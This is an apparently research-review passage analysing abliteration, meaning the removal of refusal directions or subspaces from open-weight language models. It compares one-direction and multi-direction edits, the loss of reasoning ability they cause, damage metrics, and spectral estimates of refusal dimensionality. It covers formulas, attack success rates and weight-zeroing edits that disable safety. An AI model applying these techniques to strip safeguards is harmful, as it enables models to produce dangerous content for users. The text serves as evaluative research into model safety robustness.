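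The difference-in-means direction is already an average, so independent errors cannot fully explain why it sometimes does badly. Errors that many prompts share remain after averaging. A different weighting can remove them, and the results of Evseev and colleagues suggest that weighting matters a great deal.

The edit may also remove fewer dimensions than the number of directions it deletes. Many of Piras and colleagues' directions nearly coincide, and the edit deletes them one after another instead of removing the space they span. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. After the first deletion, the second removes only 10% of what is left in their shared plane. The edit repeats both deletions at every layer, so about 14% would be left after ten layers if no layer wrote anything new to the plane. Layers do write new content there, so an edit with seven overlapping directions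 can remove less than seven full dimensions.

A larger edit might also end refusal indirectly, by removing information about the prompt that the model needs to recognise harm. Piras and colleagues found that deleting seven directions from Llama-2-7B cut the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread among harmful activations from 5.85 to 1.25. In all eight models, less spread was associated with higher attack success. They infer that the edit suppresses refusal by removing variation among harmful prompts and making their activations resemble those of harmless ones. But deleting directions along which harmful prompts differ necessarily reduces their spread, whatever those directions represent, and both measures change as more directions are deleted.

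They also argue that their 16 points capture structure that ordinary labels miss. In a simpler test, groups based on four points overlapped much less than four groups based on a benchmark's harm categories. This result also follows partly from the method, which places its points to fit the activations, while the benchmark's categories were not chosen for that purpose. Groups that fit the activations well need not correspond to separate causes of refusal.

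Refusal needs more than one direction only if no single direction works on all the prompts, as in the toy model where either signal can trigger refusal. A search cannot prove this, but it can make it more plausible if the search for one direction is as thorough as the search for several. Llama-3-8B is the most plausible case in Piras and colleagues' results, because two directions reached 82% and even the optimised single direction only 32%. The lack of a search among the 16 candidates matters most for this model.

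### Do larger or newer models need more directions?

Winninger concludes that one direction is not enough for models with 8 billion parameters or more, and suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in subspaces with more dimensions. The evidence comes from four sizes of Qwen3, where attack success with the difference-in-means direction falls from 80% in the 1.7B model to 51%, 7% and 6% in the three larger ones.

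Success on Qwen3-14B rose only from 17% with three directions removed to 19% with five. This does not fit the explanation that Qwen3-14B differs from Qwen3-8B only in how many directions must be removed, since removing more should then eventually work. It may take many more than five, or Winninger's method may not have found the right ones.

Removing one direction works well on other large models. Arditi and colleagues reached 78% or more on Qwen 72B, and Young's refined one-direction edit left 3.9% of refusals in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 13.8% in the 7B model of the same family. Young also cites a study of 24 open models by Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, who found that the ease of removing refusal varied between models and did not depend on size. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B may have resisted because of something specific to that family or to Winninger's experiment.

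Philipp Weidmann, who developed the rank-50 edit, reports that removing directions works well on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Young tested this with his five pairs of older and newer releases. Averaged over the directional edits, the newer release kept more refusal than the older one in four pairs, by 37 points for OLMo, 17 for the small Qwen pair, 11 for the large Qwen pair and 5 for Gemma. The newer Mistral release kept 1 point less.

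Some of these increases have other explanations. Before any edit, the newer Qwen and Mistral models refused 13 to 18 points more than their predecessors. After subtracting that difference, Young found almost no increase in the two Qwen pairs and a clear decrease for Mistral. The increase for Gemma came entirely from his own set of 200 requests for malicious code. On the public benchmarks, the newer Gemma refused about 7 points less than the older one after the edit.

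Only the OLMo increase exceeded run-to-run variation under both of Young's estimates of that variation. The OLMo pair also best fits the idea of more dimensions, because higher-rank edits lost less of their effect on the newer release. From the older release to the newer one, residual refusal rose by 35 and 61 points with the two one-direction edits and by 14 points with four directions, and fell by 2 points with the rank-50 edit.

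The larger Qwen pair shows a different pattern. From the older model to the newer one, the refusal left after editing rose by 27 and 10 points with the one-direction edits, fell by 5 with four directions and rose by 34 with the rank-50 edit. If newer training generally spread refusal over more dimensions, the highest-rank edit should not have lost the most effectiveness. The rank-50 result comes from a single run, though, and a publicly available rank-50 edit of the same newer model left 26% of refusals, compared with 40% for Young's.

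Young did not measure the number of dimensions in any of these models, and the paired releases also differ in size, architecture and training. Edited versions that other people had published left fewer refusals than his best edits, with 1.4% compared with 14.0% in Qwen3.8-27B and 0.7% compared with 10.8% in Olmo-3.1-32B. His one-direction edits worked poorly on Olmo-3.1-32B, which may well need more than one direction removed, but the other pairs give little reason to expect the same of newer models in general.

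## How much reasoning ability does each kind of edit cost?

If a model uses the same direction to refuse and to reason, deleting that direction weakens both. Researchers call this overlap entanglement. Young warns that deleting each additional direction removes capacity, so a subspace edit might do more damage than a rank-one edit.

### From overlap to lost signal

Suppose a model reasons with the help of a direction u, of length one, and an edit removes the k orthonormal columns of V. What remains of u is u − VVᵀu. By Pythagoras, its length is

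√(1 − c₁² − … − cₖ²)

where cᵢ is the cosine between u and the i-th removed direction. If the edit removes one direction and the cosine is 0.3, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.09), or about 95%. If it removes five directions and u has a cosine of 0.3 with each, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.45), or about 74%.

The loss depends on how much the removed directions overlap with u, not on the number of dimensions as such. In a residual stream with 4,096 numbers per token, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with u, so removing five random directions would shorten u by less than 0.1%. On this simple account, a subspace edit does serious damage only if it removes directions that the model also uses for other work.

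Lost length does not translate directly into lost ability. A later layer may only need the signal to exceed some threshold, and 74% of its length may be enough. The model may also hold the same information along other directions, or later layers may compensate for the loss.

The damage can also be greater than the loss of length implies. The shortened vector no longer points along u, so a layer that reads along u receives only 55% of the original signal in the five-direction case. An edit can also remove the difference between two vectors. Suppose two intermediate results of a calculation have coordinates (0.95, 0.3) and (0.95, −0.3), and the edit deletes the second coordinate. Each vector keeps about 95% of its length, but the two become identical, so the model can no longer distinguish the results. Researchers therefore have to test the edited model on real tasks to measure the damage.

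### One direction in ordinary chat models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that deleting one direction barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, or on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that some of its questions, such as those about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, come close to what models learn to refuse, so the drop may partly reflect a change in how the model treats these subjects rather than a loss of knowledge. The optimised directions of Wollschläger and colleagues lowered TruthfulQA scores less, so some of the loss came from the choice of direction and was avoidable.

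A later comparison found a much larger loss in one model. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested three tools that remove a refusal direction from the weights. One searches automatically through many versions of the edit, and the other two compute the edit in a single pass. These are the GSM8K scores for the three models that he also tested before editing:

| Model | Original | Automated search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
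|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the differences could be noise, but Yi-1.5-9B's drop of 18.8 points, more than a quarter of its original score, is too large to be noise. No edit lowered any of the three models' scores by more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

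Young suggests that the parts of a model that do mathematics may overlap with those that represent refusal. If that overlap were unavoidable in Yi-1.5-9B, the single-pass edits should have lowered its score too, though they may have been weaker. His main refusal results cover only the searched edit, so we cannot tell how much refusal the other two left. Each result also comes from a single run. The comparison shows that a one-direction edit can seriously damage arithmetic, but not whether the direction, the strength of the edit or the choice of layers caused the damage.

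### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models seem to lose more reasoning ability from the same kind of edit. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated one direction, estimated from the chain of thought, in each of their four models. They then tested the models on harmless questions from AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for strong school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a mix of difficult reasoning tasks). The ablated models did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 60% would drop to between 42% and 57%.

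Individual results are imprecise. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solved 18 before the edit and 15 after it would show a relative loss of 17%. But chance alone is unlikely to lower nearly every score.

Yamaguchi and colleagues take the losses as a sign that refusal and general ability are partly entangled. The way they estimated the direction may also have contributed to the losses. They used a difference in means over whole chains of thought, and a model reasons differently when it is working out an answer than when it is explaining why it should decline. The direction may therefore include some of what the model uses to work through a problem.

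A small risk of error at each token also adds up over a long answer. Suppose an edit adds a 0.1% chance, at every token, of a mistake that spoils the answer. A 300-token solution would avoid such a mistake 74% of the time, but a 3,000-token chain would avoid it only 5% of the time. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect should be smaller, but an edit that looks harmless on short answers could still reduce accuracy on long ones. Winninger notes that the Qwen3 models' reasoning can run to more than 4,000 tokens.

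Some edited models often failed to finish their reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share of unfinished generations on a set of harmful prompts rose from 2.4% to 39.9% when Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the direction estimated from the end of the prompt. Some chains of thought looped or turned into gibberish. Ablating the direction estimated from the chain of thought raised the share only to 4.1%. The benchmark results come from this second, milder edit, so they do not measure how much the first edit reduces reasoning ability.

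It is hard to say how much of the contrast with ordinary chat models comes from reasoning itself, because the tests for reasoning models are also much harder. Recent models score around 90% on GSM8K, which leaves little room to detect a loss, and an edit might damage abilities that only difficult problems require.

### Does removing several directions cost more?

Winninger tested his edits on MMLU and let the models write out their full reasoning. Qwen3-8B kept its score even after he removed several directions, but Qwen3-14B's score dropped. He cannot explain the drop, though he suggests it might be a limitation of his method.

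The edit also failed to end refusal in Qwen3-14B, where attack success stayed below 20%. If it reduced the model's general ability without removing much refusal, the method may have picked directions that matter more for other tasks. Deleting random directions from Qwen3-14B and running MMLU would show whether the model is simply more fragile.

Winninger's results also do not show how much reasoning ability a model loses when five full dimensions are deleted. To limit damage, his edit removes the first direction completely but the later ones only in part, according to how much each contributes to his classifier. If the edit in the example above removed the first direction completely and the other four at half strength, the vector u would keep 80% of its length, compared with 74% when all five are removed completely.

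Young provides the most direct comparison of one direction with several. He ran five tests on all ten of his models before and after each edit. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over the ten models:

| Test | One direction, plain | One direction, refined | Four directions | Rank 50 |
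|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| GSM8K | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| IFEval | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| HumanEval | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| MBPP | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Average of the five | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Removing four directions reduced reasoning ability about as much as removing one. A single score has a standard error of 0.7 to 3.9 points, so the small differences between the first three columns are not meaningful, even after averaging. The rank-50 edit reduced reasoning ability more, mostly in programming. In OLMo-2-32B, it lowered the MBPP score by 13.2 points and the average of the five tests by 4.2.

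In Gemma-4-31B, unlike in the averages across models, the four-direction edit did more harm than the one-direction edits. It lowered MBPP by 8.4 points and the benchmark average by 2.8, while the plain and refined one-direction edits lowered the average by 1.2 and 0.5. In OLMo-2-32B, the plain one-direction edit did more harm, lowering the average by 2.2 points compared with 1.1 for the four-direction edit. Young made each edit once per model in the larger pairs, so an unlucky search could partly explain either result.

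These tests may understate how much reasoning ability the edits remove from models that normally reason before they answer, because Young ran them with reasoning turned off. The larger losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues found appeared when the models wrote out long chains of thought. None of the studies discussed here has repeated Young's comparison under those conditions.

### Comparing edits at equal refusal

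A weak edit can seem to do little harm to reasoning only because it changes the model little. In Gemma-4-31B, for example, the plain one-direction edit slightly reduced reasoning ability but left refusal intact. A fair comparison would adjust the edits until each left the same refusal rate, then measure how much reasoning ability was lost with each.

In his earlier comparison of tools, Young suggested matching them by refusal rate, or plotting reasoning ability against refusal for edits of many strengths. None of the studies discussed here compares one direction with several in either way. Young's later study instead held constant the change in the model's first word on harmless prompts.

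His later results allow a rough comparison, because in four of the ten models the refined one-direction edit and the four-direction edit happened to leave refusal rates within four points of each other. On the average of the five tests, the four-direction edit scored 1.2 points higher than the one-direction edit in Mistral-Small-2409, 0.6 lower in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 0.1 lower in each of the two small Qwen models. Four models are too few to rule out a modest difference, but there is no sign here that removing four directions consistently lowers scores more than removing one.

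Removing almost all refusal can leave reasoning ability nearly intact, at least on these tests. The published edits of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that left only about 1% of refusals lowered the average score by less than a point, while some edits that removed less refusal lowered it more. The amount of refusal removed is therefore a poor predictor of how much ability is lost.

### Why the first word is a poor guide

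People who make these edits need a quick way to tell whether they have damaged the model. Many compare the probabilities that the original and edited models give to each possible first token of a reply to a harmless prompt. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the original probability of token i and qᵢ the edited one. D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they move apart. Young allowed a divergence of at most 0.1 when he selected his edits.

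Young tested the corrected version of the refined edit on the four models that rescale each block's output, and it still caused large losses despite that limit. In Gemma-4-31B, first-token divergence was just 0.061, but the average score fell by 21.4 points. HumanEval dropped by 53.0 points, MBPP by 33.6, IFEval by 10.4 and MMLU-Pro by 9.7. Those four losses account for nearly all of the average drop, so GSM8K can hardly have changed, and checking only the first token and grade-school maths would have missed the damage.

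In OLMo-2-32B, the corrected edit had a divergence of 0.085 and lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. No score changed significantly in the other two models.

The first token reveals little because it is often almost fixed. Winninger observes that Qwen3 opens its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse. An edit could leave that word unchanged and still disrupt the hundreds of tokens that follow. Young measured the divergence on 100 general instructions, which may hardly use the abilities that a programming test requires.

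Across 56 edited models, Young found no correlation between first-token divergence and the change in ability (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1). But he had already discarded every edit with a divergence above 0.1, and even a useful measure might show no pattern over so narrow a range. The two large losses under that limit are stronger evidence that divergence is a poor measure of lost ability. His 2025 comparison, which applied no such limit, also supports this. The searched edit produced a divergence of 0.043 in DeepSeek-7B and 0.317 in Mistral-7B, but DeepSeek-7B lost 4.5 points on GSM8K and Mistral-7B lost almost none.

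Measuring divergence over whole replies is more informative. Young fed the original model's replies to each edited model and measured how much less likely the replies' tokens had become. Edits that diverged more tended to lose more ability (correlation −0.48). In Gemma-4-31B, the divergence was 0.128 for the corrected edit and 0.007 for the uncorrected one, so the corrected edit's loss of ability could have been suspected from this measure.

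The divergence does not limit the damage either. The rank-50 edit of the same model had a divergence of 0.279, more than twice that of the corrected edit, but lost only 2.2 points. A model can change its wording a lot and still get the answer right. The divergence is also measured with the edited model given the original's text at every step, so one mistake cannot lead to the next as it would in the edited model's own reply. Averaging over all the tokens can also hide a large change in the few that decide the answer.

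Winninger makes a related objection to cross-entropy loss, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a given text. He considers it too weak a check on models that depend on long reasoning, so he had them write out complete answers to the MMLU questions.

### Separating safety from ability in the weights

If refusal and reasoning share some directions, some parts of the model may still serve only one of them. Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for such parts in the weights. According to Young's summary, the weights critical for safety make up about 3% of parameters and 2.5% of ranks, and are separate from those that matter for general usefulness.

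A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096, so 2.5% of the ranks can still be about 100 directions. The finding therefore fits the idea that safety is concentrated in the weights, but it does not support the stronger claim that safety has rank one. It is also consistent with the success of rank-one edits, since editing one well-chosen direction may disable a mechanism that involves many others.

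Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, applied both versions of the idea to Llama 2 7B. The version that works on individual weights scores each weight by its size times the strength of its input. They computed these scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary helpful answers. They then set to zero the weights that scored highest for refusals, except those that also scored highly for helpful answers.

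The version that works on ranks resembles a subspace edit. For each matrix W, the researchers found the main directions of its output during refusals, which form the columns of S, and the main directions during helpful answers, which form the columns of U. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − (I − UUᵀ)SSᵀW

An ordinary subspace edit would subtract SSᵀW. The extra factor (I − UUᵀ) removes the part of that change along the utility directions, so the output along those directions stays the same.

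This edit protects the utility direction but still changes helpful answers. Suppose the utility direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). An output of pure utility, (1, 0), has a component of 0.6 along the safety direction. The edit subtracts the part of that component that is perpendicular to the utility direction, which changes the output to (1, −0.48). The utility signal is intact, but the edit has added a second signal. Later layers may react to it, so preserving the utility direction does not guarantee that the model keeps the abilities that depend on it.

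The results for individual weights show how the cost grew as the researchers removed more. Accuracy is the score on tinyBenchmarks, a shortened set of general tests, where the original model scored 52.2%:

| Share of all weights set to zero | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |
| 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| 0.23% | 58% | 51.3% |
| 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |

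Setting 0.19% of the weights to zero was enough for about half of the attacks to succeed, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. This supports the view that refusal is partly separate from reasoning ability. However, that small share is still about 13 million weights. The attack success rates may be too high, because the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

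The lower rows are evidence against a clean separation. The edit that raised attack success to 91% lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, nearly a tenth of the original score. The rank-based edit, applied to every matrix, reached 87% attack success and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, close to the 2.5 points lost with the weight-based edit at 86%. Keeping only the largest tenth of the rank-based edit's changes gave 71% attack success and a 2.1-point loss. With both methods, removing the first part of refusal reduced accuracy only slightly, and removing the rest reduced it further.

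One explanation is entanglement, and another is that zeroing 3% of a model's weights does some harm whichever weights are chosen. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights would help distinguish these explanations, but Karamat and Chamon leave that comparison to future work.

The selection of weights also limits what the experiment can show about how separate safety is from helpfulness. The experiment excluded weights that scored highly for both refusals and helpful answers, so the remaining set was bound to look specific to safety, but the excluded weights may be just as important for refusal. The safety scores came from the text of refusals, so some of the selected weights may help the model phrase an apology but not recognise harm.

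Young raises a similar problem for edits designed to leave harmless activations unchanged. If harmful and harmless prompts share directions, protecting those directions may also preserve refusal. An editor would then have to accept either some remaining refusal or some loss of ability. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, which was released in 2023, so they cannot show how often this trade-off arises in newer models. Young notes that safety may be spread more widely through the newer models' weights.

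## Can the number of directions be measured before a model is changed?

A developer about to publish a model, or an auditor checking one, may want to know how many directions its refusal depends on. The direct test is to remove directions until the model stops refusing. This requires searching for the right directions, and if the model still refuses, the search may just have missed one. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate the number from the unedited model's activations.

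### From a spectrum to a number

Most of these estimates start from a matrix with one row per prompt. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) computes each row by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the activation for a harmful one. The average of the rows is the difference-in-means direction. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives perpendicular directions, each with a singular value σ that is larger the further the rows extend along it. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the matrix's spectrum.

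One way to reduce a spectrum to a single number is to count the directions needed to reach a chosen share of Σσ², often 80%. Researchers usually call this the number of components needed for 80% of the variance. Maskey and colleagues used it to compare over-refusal with refusal of harmful prompts. Pan and colleagues' effective rank is the same count with an adjustable threshold.

Stable rank needs no threshold. It divides the total by the largest term:

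stable rank = Σσ² / σ₁²

The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum:

participation ratio = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count. If D singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one tiny singular value barely changes the ratio but raises the ordinary rank by one.

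A matrix with singular values 10, 3, 3 and 3 has an ordinary rank of 4, but other measures give smaller numbers. The squared singular values are 100, 9, 9 and 9, which add up to 127. The first direction accounts for 79% of this total and the first two for 86%, so two directions are needed to reach 80%. The stable rank is 127/100, or 1.27. The participation ratio is 127²/(100² + 3 × 9²), or about 1.57. Lowering the 80% threshold to 75% would reduce the number of directions needed from two to one, and raising it to 90% would increase the number to three.

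The answer also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average row first. Labunets computes stable rank without doing so, so every row still includes the shift that harmful prompts have in common. Principal component analysis subtracts the average and measures only how harmful prompts differ from one another. If the singular value of 10 came entirely from the common shift, subtracting the average would leave 3, 3 and 3, and all three measures would give 3. Both versions are valid, but the first could give a low number and the second a high number for the same model.

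Small, unrelated variation matters too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to averaged token representations, points out that noise spread evenly over all dimensions pushes the ratio up towards the size of the whole space. Suppose that noise adds just 0.05 to the squared singular value in each of 4,000 dimensions. The table shows the effect on the example:

| Measure | Original spectrum | Average row subtracted | Noise added |
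|---|---|---|---|
| Components for 80% of variance | 2 | 3 | 2,692 |
| Stable rank | 1.27 | 3 | 3.27 |
| Participation ratio | 1.57 | 3 | 10.4 |

Winninger derives the spectrum from the classifier he trained to find refusal directions. If g is the gradient of the classifier's output at a given activation, averaging ggᵀ over all prompts gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are his directions. Each eigenvalue measures how sensitive the classifier is to the corresponding direction. If the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the third, one might infer that refusal has three dimensions. Unlike a count based on variance, this method gives little weight to a direction along which activations vary a lot if it does not help with the classification.

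### Why variance does not measure effect

A spectrum describes the activations, but not what later layers do with them. For the three harmful prompts of the toy model with two signals, the squared singular values are about 3.5 and 1.0, so the stable rank is 1.29, the participation ratio is 1.53, and two components are needed to reach 80% of the total. These figures are the same under the sum rule, where deleting one direction ends refusal, and under the either-signal rule, where no single deletion does, so no formula based on this spectrum alone could give the right number of directions for both.

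In real models, prompts also vary in subject, wording and task, and this variation can be larger than the variation connected with refusal. Maskey and colleagues measured how well groups of activations separate in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from −1 to 1. Groups defined by task scored 0.45, while wrongly refused and answered prompts within the same task scored 0.17. The leading components of such data are therefore likely to describe the task. Similarly, Pan and colleagues could not predict refusal from even the best of the leading components of a trained model's activations, but they could predict it from components of the change produced by safety training.

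The direction that controls refusal can even have unusually low variance. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* places OLMo-3-7B's refusal direction in the lowest tenth of dimensions ranked by variance. Removing it nevertheless lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left the model's moral judgments almost unchanged. Keeping only the high-variance components of the activations would have discarded this direction.

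Labunets warns that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction causes refusal. A layer's stable rank can be high when its refusal direction has little effect on behaviour, or low when the effect is strong. For example, the version of OLMo-2-1B trained only on example answers refused nearly all of the harmful test prompts, as did later versions, and its stable ranks were similar to theirs across layers. Yet ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal considerably less in this version than in the later ones.

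One response is to choose components by their connection with the model's decision instead of their variance. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) told each model to begin its reply with REFUSE or COMPLY and measured how much more probable one word was than the other. They ranked components by how closely each tracked this difference. They say they use principal component analysis to estimate a subspace, not as evidence that each component is a mechanism.

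They also tested whether geometry predicts the effect of an intervention. For each of five categories of refusal, such as copyright or deception, they estimated a two-dimensional subspace, removed it, and measured how the preference for REFUSE changed in the other categories on new prompts. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, removing random subspaces of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times smaller, so the estimated subspaces clearly affect this preference. But the overlap between two subspaces poorly predicted how strongly removing one affected the other's category. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B, which accounts for only 12% of the variation, and about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B. Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

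Removing a subspace tended to have a larger effect when it also lay close to the components that tracked the decision, so information about behaviour seems to improve the prediction. However, choosing the word REFUSE when told to pick between two labels is not quite the same as declining a request in an ordinary conversation. Sharma and colleagues also chose two dimensions for each category by comparing several sizes, rather than deriving the number from the spectrum.

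### Separating prompts without controlling refusal

Classifier-based measures avoid some of these problems because they capture only the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. But a direction can separate the two groups very well without encoding the decision to refuse.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared the difference-in-means direction with a whitened direction in Llama-3.2-1B. Whitening divides out the ordinary variation of the activations, which gives more weight to small but consistent differences. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along a refusal signal whose variance is 0.16, and by 0.1 along a feature of their wording whose variance is 0.0001. If the two vary independently, whitening divides each difference by its variance, which gives 12.5 for the refusal signal and 1,000 for the wording feature. The whitened direction then points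 almost entirely along the wording feature, and removing it would leave the refusal signal nearly intact.

The researchers scored separation by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored the effect of removal with a classifier that rates how far replies comply with harmful requests, from 0 to 1:

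| Direction removed from the undefended model | AUC on new prompts | Harm score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.997 | 0.54 |
| Whitened | 1.000 | 0.40 |

The harm score before any removal was 0.08. The whitened direction separated the prompts at least as well as the usual estimate, but removing it had a weaker effect on refusal. Because it had some effect, it probably overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse. Both AUC scores are so close to 1 that they could not have predicted the gap in harm. The contrast was much sharper in a version of the model that Brugere and colleagues had trained to resist such edits, where the whitened direction had an AUC of 0.999 but removing it left the harm score at 0.04.

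The whitened direction separated harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer, before the model could have done much to determine its response. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the direction tracks the prompt's content. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) similarly found that three forms of prompt were separable at layer 1, but that activations along a difference-in-means direction did not predict refusal with an AUC above 0.95 until layer 31. The AUC peaked at 0.998 between layers 50 and 55.

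Winninger's eigenvalues face the same difficulty, because he trains his classifier to identify which prompts are harmful, not which ones the model refuses. He says one could infer the number of directions from the eigenvalues, but that their relationship to actual performance is "not clear" in his experiments. Only the first of his five directions reliably induced refusal when added to Qwen3-8B, so the eigenvalues did not match each direction's separate effect.

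The number of non-zero eigenvalues also depends on the starting matrix. Winninger's method updates its matrix several times, and each gradient is confined to the directions already present in the current matrix. He notes that a starting matrix of rank one therefore stays at rank one. To avoid this, he adds a higher-rank matrix at the start. The method then can't find more dimensions than the rank of that starting matrix, even if the model's refusal uses more.

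### The same model can give different counts

Changing only the prompts can change the stable rank. Labunets took one fixed version of OLMo-2-1B and nine sets of 80 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused. The prompts came from a dataset that pairs each one with a written refusal. The written refusals all began with the same word in the least varied set, and with 16 different words in the most varied. The stable rank of the activations rose with this variety in the middle and late layers. Stable rank therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, so comparing two models requires using the same prompts for both.

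This experiment also provides some of the best evidence that stable rank might be useful. On the sets with a higher stable rank, ablating one direction increased harmful replies less and reduced refusal slightly less. But the openings of the model's own refusals varied far less than those in the dataset, so something else about the prompts, such as their subject, may have raised the stable rank. Labunets tested each ablation on the same prompts used to estimate the direction, and did not test removing several directions, so the results cannot show whether a stable rank near 3 means that removing three directions would be enough.

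Matching prompts more closely removes some unwanted variation but can introduce another kind. Sharma and colleagues presented each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of the effect of the request's subject. But the difference also reflects the two instructions, and refusal in response to an explicit instruction may work differently from ordinary safety refusal, as Wang and colleagues found.

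The measurement also depends on the layer. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio of ordinary sentences rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Pan and colleagues measured the effective rank of the change from safety training, which also peaked well after the first ten layers. A single figure for a whole model doesn't show these differences, and averaging over layers gives equal weight to layers where the refusal direction may have little effect.

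The count can differ several-fold depending on the token at which it is measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measured participation ratios in four models. At the token where each model is about to start its reply, the ratios ranged from 8.6 to 14.7. At tokens within the prompt text, they were above 33 in all three models with reported figures. These ratios describe the activations in general, not refusal alone, so they do not mean that refusal has 8 to 15 dimensions. They also depend on how the activations are scaled. Rescaling every coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to have the same variance raised the ratio from 10.3 to 14.2.

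The effect of removing a direction varies with token position too. Brugere and colleagues estimated a difference-in-means direction at each of the last five tokens of the prompt in undefended Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction gave a harm score between 0.29 and 0.76, depending on the token. A measurement taken at one position may therefore be of little use for judging a direction estimated at another.

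The number of prompts introduces a more predictable error. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows

1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

where P is the number of prompts and Q the number of coordinates measured. In a language model, Q is usually in the thousands and has little effect. If the true value is 50, 60 prompts give an estimate of about 27 and 500 prompts give about 45. Two auditors who studied the same model with different numbers of prompts could wrongly conclude that they had found different geometries.

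The error arises because the usual formula averages products of activations, including those in which the same prompt appears more than once. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over distinct prompts. They tested the correction on Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they reduced the number of sentences, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant while the usual one fell. *Through the Looking Glass* recommends splitting the data into two halves and keeping only the variation they share, which also removes the upward bias from noise.

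Small samples are a less likely explanation for very low readings. Labunets reports stable ranks of about 1 to 3 from 60 prompts, far below the maximum of 60 that the sample allows. Small samples distort measures of separation more. If activations have more coordinates than there are prompts, some direction will generally separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Separation is therefore informative only if it also holds on new prompts, which is how Brugere and colleagues tested it.

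Brugere and colleagues estimated refusal directions from separate sets of 300 prompts in undefended Llama-3.2-1B, and the directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This rules out large sampling errors, but all the sets came from the same pool, so a direction that tracks the pool's typical wording rather than refusal could be just as reproducible.

### What a valid estimator would have to show

An estimator of the number of directions needs a checkable target. For the security of open weights, the natural target is the smallest number of directions that must be removed together to end refusal, given a limit on the damage to other abilities. Researchers would have to fix the prompts, layer, token position and formula in advance, then predict this number. For example, they might predict that one direction is enough to bring residual refusal below 10% in one model but that another needs three,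 with a loss of at most two points on a set of benchmarks.

Researchers would then have to intervene on models and with prompts that were not used to design the estimator. For a fair test, they would search as hard for one direction as for three and include random subspaces of the same size. If removing one direction ended refusal in the second model, the prediction would be wrong.

The estimator would also have to do better than always answering "one", which is right 80% of the time if one direction is enough in eight models out of ten. A convincing test would therefore need enough models where one direction is enough and enough where it is not. Using thousands of prompts would not make up for testing too few models.

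Testing models from several families is particularly important because the same edit can have opposite side effects in different families. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared unedited models from two families with versions edited by the same method, using decisions that the unedited models never refused to make. The researchers had registered some of their predictions in advance. Optimism shifted in both families, but removing refusal raised expressed confidence in one and lowered it in the other. A study of either family alone would not have revealed this difference. A rule that links a spectrum to the effect of an edit could likewise hold in one family and fail in another.

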